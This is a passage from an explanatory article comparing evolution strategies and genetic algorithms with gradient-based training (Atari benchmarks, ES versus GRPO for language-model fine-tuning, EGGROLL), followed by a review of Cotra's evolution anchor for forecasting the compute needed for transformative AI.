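In reinforcement learning, unlike in tasks with known right answers, gradient-based methods also have to estimate the gradient, as ES does, because they usually can't backpropagate through the game or the robot. Policy-gradient methods try random actions and then use backpropagation to make the rewarded ones more likely. Salimans and colleagues point out that the noise in the simplest of these estimates grows with the number of actions in an episode, while the noise in ES does not. ES therefore looks best when episodes are long and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward.

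Even so, the formula makes it surprising that ES can fine-tune a large language model (train it further on a particular task) with a small population. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 perturbations, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

Liang and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Neural Thickets* (2026), suggest this is because a small number of directions in the space of weights account for most of the possible improvement in fine-tuning. Suppose only 100 directions affect the reward. Within those 100, the squared cosine for 30 perturbations is about 30/130, or 0.23, which makes the gradient estimate usable. The weights still move sideways in the other billions of directions, but this has little effect on the reward. Salimans and colleagues (2017) had similarly argued that the difficulty of the problem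 matters rather than the number of weights, since feeding a model two copies of every input doubles its weights without making the problem harder.

Later measurements fit this account. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, treat the sideways movement as a random walk, whose squared length after T steps should be α²dT/N. For their 4-billion-weight model and settings, the predicted distance is about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. Gradient-based training on the same tasks reached similar accuracy but moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84. So nearly all of the distance ES covers is random movement that has little effect on accuracy.

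Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models get by with smaller populations. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 cost a 0.5-billion-weight model 0.035 of training reward and a 3-billion-weight model only 0.003. (The larger model was already scoring about 0.9, so it also had less room to differ.)

Dailey and colleagues describe a "paradox" in which θ can keep improving while every perturbed copy does worse than θ itself. They saw this for long stretches when fine-tuning 7-billion-weight models on small Sudoku puzzles. This is possible because, with their settings, each perturbation is about 11 times as long as the update that ES builds from all 30. If the harm from random movement grows with the square of the distance, the update does about 1/120 as much harm as a perturbation, yet it moves roughly half as far uphill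 as a typical uphill-leaning one. Averaging also aligns the update better with the gradient. On a linear reward, the weighted average of 30 perturbations has a squared cosine with the gradient of about 30/d, compared with about 4/d for the best single perturbation. When Dailey and colleagues followed a shrunken copy of the best perturbation instead, the model improved, but by clearly less.

### The Atari test of 2017

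Such and colleagues compared their GA with ES and two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods on 13 Atari games. The gradient-based methods were DQN, which learns the value of each action, and A3C, a policy-gradient method. The table shows results for six of the games, including those of the best of a large number of random networks.

| | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Deep GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
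| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 1 or 4 hours |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

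Across all 13 games, the GA, ES and DQN each had the best score on three, and A3C did on four. Salimans and colleagues had reported a similarly close result on 51 games, where ES beat A3C on 23 and lost on 28.

The test is a weak basis for ranking the methods. DQN saw a fifth as many frames as the GA but used five times as much computation, so each method had an advantage. Such and colleagues chose the original DQN over stronger existing variants, reasoning that their GA was basic too. They also chose the GA's settings by trying 36 combinations on six of the 13 games.

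The random search results further weaken the case for evolution. Random networks beat DQN on Frostbite, Venture and Skiing, the same three games where the GA came first. The GA beat random search on every game, significantly on nine, so selection did help. But where random weights outscore a week of DQN training, the GA's win is better evidence that DQN failed on that game than that evolution is strong.

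The GA did worse at humanoid walking, where it took about 15 times as long as ES and ended slightly behind. Such and colleagues could not explain why. On Atari, gradient-based reinforcement learning soon far exceeded all these scores. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set, though it used far more frames than anyone had in 2017.

### Fine-tuning language models: ES against GRPO

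Researchers have taken up the comparison again with language models, where the usual gradient-based method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker scores them. Training by backpropagation then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Qiu and colleagues used the Countdown task, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, ES raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5%. ES outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models they tried. It used the same settings for every model, whereas they tuned the reinforcement learning methods for each model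 with a small grid search.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, ES mostly scored 3 or 4 points lower than GRPO, though it scored 1.4 points higher in one comparison and 22 points lower in another. Two of the models appear in both papers, so we can see where the disagreement comes from. The figures are Countdown accuracy in per cent, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings.

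| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO scored 14.5 in the first and 37.6 in the second. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, but GRPO improved much more. The evaluations may have differed in other ways, but GRPO was probably badly set up in the first study, and this probably accounts for much of the 28-point lead on the 3-billion-weight model. Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods on a newer 4-billion-weight model and found a smaller gap. After 300 steps, ES led GRPO on all four tasks by between 1.5 and 5.2 points.

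Abdi and colleagues' more serious criticism was that ES causes forgetting. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually by about 10%. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score held steady. They attributed the forgetting to ES changing the weights much more than GRPO did.

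Hoy and colleagues found that the damage depends on when training stops. When they trained one model on four tasks in a row, 300 ES steps per task eroded performance on the earlier tasks, but 100 steps mostly did not. Stopping early left ES well behind GRPO on chemistry questions (68.1% against 74.9%), and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell by 3.7 points with ES while rising by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

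Ba and colleagues replied in August 2026 that large weight changes need not mean forgetting. In their runs, ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but undoing most of the smaller changes barely affected accuracy on the target task, and scores on other tasks mostly held up. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples. That is plausible, but Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so neither study can separate the effect of the method from that of the small training set. For now, it makes sense to test a model on unrelated tasks while fine-tuning it with ES.

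ES compares better with GRPO when a model gets many attempts at each problem, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. GRPO tends to concentrate a model on the answers that already work, which helps the first attempt but can remove rarer correct answers. When Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, GRPO had the better average on the first attempt, but ES had the better average with 16 or 32 attempts. Its pass@32 advantage was between about 1 and 3.5 points, depending on the model. On the largest model, with 7 billion weights, first-attempt accuracy was slightly lower after ES training than before it.

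Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with ES typically ahead from the third attempt on. Their laboratory also produced Qiu and colleagues' paper. For the larger models, they compared their own ES training with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had released, so those runs are not closely matched. But Ba and colleagues, who work elsewhere, found the same pattern, which makes this the best-supported advantage of ES over GRPO. This advantage would matter most in systems like FunSearch, where an automatic scorer can pick one good answer out of thousands.

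### EGGROLL and training from scratch

Large populations are slow on graphics processors (GPUs), because every perturbed network has its own weights and needs its own matrix multiplications. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method called EGGROLL. For an m × n weight matrix M, it draws two thin random matrices, A (m × r) and B (n × r), and uses ABᵀ/√r as the perturbation. With r = 1, perturbing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The GPU can then multiply by M for the whole population in one batch and add a correction for each member that takes little computation. On billion-weight models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. The update can still change the matrix in any direction, because it adds up many of these perturbations.

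Sarkar and colleagues also proved when ES becomes gradient ascent. A perturbation's length is about σ√d, so if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the perturbed networks get so close to θ that the reward is nearly linear around them, and the expected update converges to the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, some effects of curvature remain, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge. The theorem describes the average over unlimited perturbations, so it does not remove the N/(N + d) noise of a finite population. The smallest σ is also not the best in practice. Dailey and colleagues made much less progress on Sudoku when they cut σ from 0.001 to 0.00025 or 0.0001.

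One EGGROLL experiment trained a small language model from scratch. The model was a recurrent network (one that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward) with 8-bit integer weights and no activation functions except the clipping of numbers that overflow. Backpropagation works poorly on such a design. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of its error in predicting the next character (lower is better). A Transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58.

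ES needed about 180 times the GPU-hours for this. The two networks also had different architectures and number formats, and the Transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, although Transformers usually train better with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Both scores are much worse than those of modern language models, which get below 1 bit per byte. The experiment shows that ES can train a network that is awkward to train with gradient descent, and that extra computation can get more from limited data, but it gives no reason to pretrain an ordinary Transformer this way. Small populations did much worse, as one would expect if the few helpful directions that Liang and colleagues describe exist only in pretrained models.

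EGGROLL looks more practical for fine-tuning. A 1.5-billion-weight recurrent model scored 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO, using the same GPU for the same time. EGGROLL did better partly because ES stores no data for a backward pass, so the GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. But Sarkar and colleagues chose a recurrent model because it suits generating many answers in parallel, and the two methods performed about equally on Qwen Transformers.

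### What a fair comparison has to match

Comparisons between ES and gradient-based methods should report data, computation and wall-clock time separately, because ES can use more of one to save another, and an experimenter who equalizes only one can choose the one that favors a preferred method. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much game data as A3C to match it on most games, but skipping backpropagation reduced the computation per frame, and using 720 processor cores shortened training to an hour. A robotics team that has to run every trial on a real machine would care about the amount of data, while a laboratory with idle processors would care about the training time.

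Both methods must also get the same budget for trying out settings, and the baseline must reproduce the best published score for that model. The stopping point is one of those settings. Hoy and colleagues' result on chemistry reverses between 100 and 300 steps, so both methods should stop by the same rule, applied to data that neither trained on.

Finally, both methods should train the same architecture from the same starting weights. If the claim is that ES can train networks that backpropagation can't, its network should be compared with the best one that backpropagation can train on the same budget with a good optimiser. Random search should also be included, since it takes little compute.

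## How evolution is used to estimate the compute that advanced AI needs

Natural selection is an evolutionary search, and it produced human intelligence. Some forecasters therefore use the computation that animal brains have done over evolutionary history to estimate how much computation, or compute, it might take to train an advanced AI. They count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on real numbers.

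Proponents argue that a computer that repeated all of evolution's computation should also find intelligence, and that a better search should need less computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe several inefficiencies in natural selection. It doesn't favour intelligence as such, and a better brain can use so much energy, or take so long to mature, that it brings no advantage. Much of the selection goes into unrelated competition, such as that between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid these inefficiencies fairly easily, but they could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

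A looser version of the argument doesn't require an estimate of compute. If a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. That may be right, but it depends on how good engineers are at finding new methods, and evolution provides no evidence about that.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. "Transformative" here means having at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The evolution anchor multiplies three rough numbers:

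10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The 10¹⁶ seconds are roughly the time since the first nervous systems, which Cotra dates to about 600 million years ago. The typical creature is a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra assumed each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. Today's 7 billion humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, together perform slightly less computation than the worms, and for most of evolutionary history there were no humans.

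Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same factor. Cotra's range for the nematode population, 10²⁰ to 10²², alone moves the total from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴² FLOP. The computation per neuron is even less certain. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, and calculated that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year. The range is wide mainly because a simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, while a very detailed one takes more than a billion.

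Cotra combined the evolution anchor with five others. Each anchor estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and Cotra weighted each by the probability that it best describes the minimum required.

| Anchor | Basis | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network; one training example covers about 30 seconds of experience | 10³¹ | 20% |
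| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network; one example covers about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network; one example covers about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

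Cotra estimated about a 90% chance that compute on this scale would be enough. This is higher than the 10% weight on the evolution anchor because evolution's compute would also be enough if any of the anchors with lower compute estimates were right.

Cotra had several reasons to treat the anchor as a high estimate. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP in training. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, evolution performs that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Natural populations were also probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support. Natural fitness is also a noisy measure of cleverness because a clever animal can die by accident,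 whereas an artificial test can measure cleverness directly. Even so, Cotra left the estimate centred on 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly to make up for computation it omits, such as simulating the DNA of early animals that had very few neurons.

### The cost of the environment

The anchor counts only the activity of neurons, but a computer would also have to simulate the environment they respond to. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of the objections, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) tried to estimate how much compute this would take and found no reliable way to do it. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware for an atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to the anchor's 10⁴¹. At the other extreme, they cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating people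 and their surroundings atom by atom.

The compute needed to simulate the environment depends on how much detail each creature needs. Using as much compute for the environment as for the brains would only double the total. This would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for every square metre of the Earth, but only 10⁴ FLOP per second for every worm. Giving each of the 10²¹ creatures 10¹² FLOP per second, less than one modern graphics card can deliver, would raise the total to 10⁴⁹ FLOP.

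Shulman and Bostrom reply that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An environment that rewards abstract reasoning could be much simpler, like the games and mathematical problems on which researchers already test AI. That is plausible, but as Ahuja and Schmidt note, a forecaster who assumes a simpler environment is relying on a guess about how much compute a different search would need, rather than on how much evolution used.

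### Whether evolution was lucky

The anchor also assumes that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if success were common. This is an observation selection effect, because no one exists on the other planets to observe that evolution failed to produce intelligence.

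How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If you started out undecided, you should then think it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely that intelligence evolves easily than that it doesn't, and the objection disappears. But it seems suspicious to learn so much about biology from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so your existence is no evidence about how easily it evolves.

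Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evolutionary developments that our existence did not require. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent independently, so those steps were probably not flukes. But nervous systems like ours and human-level intelligence each evolved only once on Earth, so either could still have taken extraordinary luck.

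The timing of evolution limits how many hard steps it could have completed by luck. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks in sequence, some of which would normally take days or years. In the rare cases where the burglar succeeds, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard they are, and about that much time is left at the end. The Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, which suggests only a handful of hard steps. Probably at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

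Under the same model, the correction to the anchor is smaller than the rarity of intelligent life might suggest. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so running one planet for longer helps far more than starting again on many planets. For example, Ahuja and Schmidt report that the economist Robin Hanson's median scenario has about six hard steps and one expanding civilisation for every 10²⁰ planets. Simulating all those planets would multiply the compute by 10²⁰, but running a single planet for longer would multiply it by only about 10^(20/6), or roughly 2,000. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by Ege Erdil that the correction is at most six orders of magnitude. It could be zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all arose in the past 10 million years. These figures depend on Hanson's model, which nobody can test on another planet.

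### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil also estimated evolution's computation from the energy available to it. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. After rough deductions for inefficiency, Erdil arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy that a human brain or whole body uses per FLOP. They reasoned that this should still give an upper bound, because people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole does. Their bounds were 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body, with best guesses of about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

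The agreement with Cotra's 10⁴¹ is less reassuring than it looks. At the efficiency of a brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a billion years of that energy would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's bounds are millions of times lower, so they must also depend on other large deductions or on a much lower figure for the brain's computation, either of which would be hard to estimate precisely. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting energy into FLOP this way "might be fundamentally flawed".

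### Whether biology predicts anything about AI

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. The essay is an imagined dialogue that opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that different methods use computation so differently that the amount one needed can't be used to estimate the amount another will need. He also argues that progress depends on new methods, and that nobody knows in advance how much compute those will need. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines a Victorian scientist trying to predict when the first spaceship will appear by extrapolating the growth of ships to the size of the Moon.

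Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that Cotra's estimates are useful for bounding the date of transformative AI, not for pinpointing it. He argued that once a brute-force route becomes affordable, someone will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, so new methods, including ones nobody has thought of yet, would only make the date earlier.

This answer works only if the brute-force route would succeed, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that models like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to these models would probably work after decades of further improvement. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that no new paradigm has yet arrived and that scaling has mostly kept working,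 which favours Karnofsky. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra predicted, and he looks right about that.

### Is there an exchange rate between evolution and gradient descent?

The ratio between the compute that evolution needs and the compute that gradient descent needs depends on the number of weights, the task and the noise in the scores, so neuroevolution experiments don't provide a fixed number, such as a thousand, by which a forecaster could divide 10⁴¹. By the N/(N + d) formula, the compute needed for a good gradient estimate grows with the number of weights, yet 30 perturbations per step were enough to fine-tune large models. EGGROLL took about 180 times the GPU-hours of backpropagation to train a small model from scratch, but a simple genetic algorithm beat DQN and A3C on some Atari games.

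Those experiments also searched directly over a network's weights, whereas natural selection acts on genomes. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses one by one, and each brain does much of its learning during its lifetime. So even if evolving weights always took a fixed multiple of the compute that gradient descent needs, that multiple could not be used to convert the compute of natural evolution into an equivalent amount for gradient descent.

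The experiments do support the weaker claim that evolution usually takes more compute than gradient descent to train a large network. Marius Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% for a similar reason, according to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of his critique.

### The anchor and the AI of 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used in AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's rate, evolution did that much computation every 50 seconds, and the anchor is 200 trillion times larger. The anchor assumes 2020 methods, so a fair comparison should account for the five years of algorithmic progress before Grok 4's release in 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still about 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Newer models may have used more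 compute, but even a run a hundred times larger would be about 10 orders of magnitude below it.

AI systems can now do long pieces of skilled work with far less compute than evolution used. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This is consistent with the anchor as an upper bound, which can be correct even if it is far higher than the compute needed. But the anchor now matters to a forecast only if progress stalls and the remaining abilities need vastly more compute.

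Cotra's overall forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*. By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. Alexander attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figures show them becoming about three times as efficient each year. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

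Leading forecasts now start from measurements of AI systems themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.
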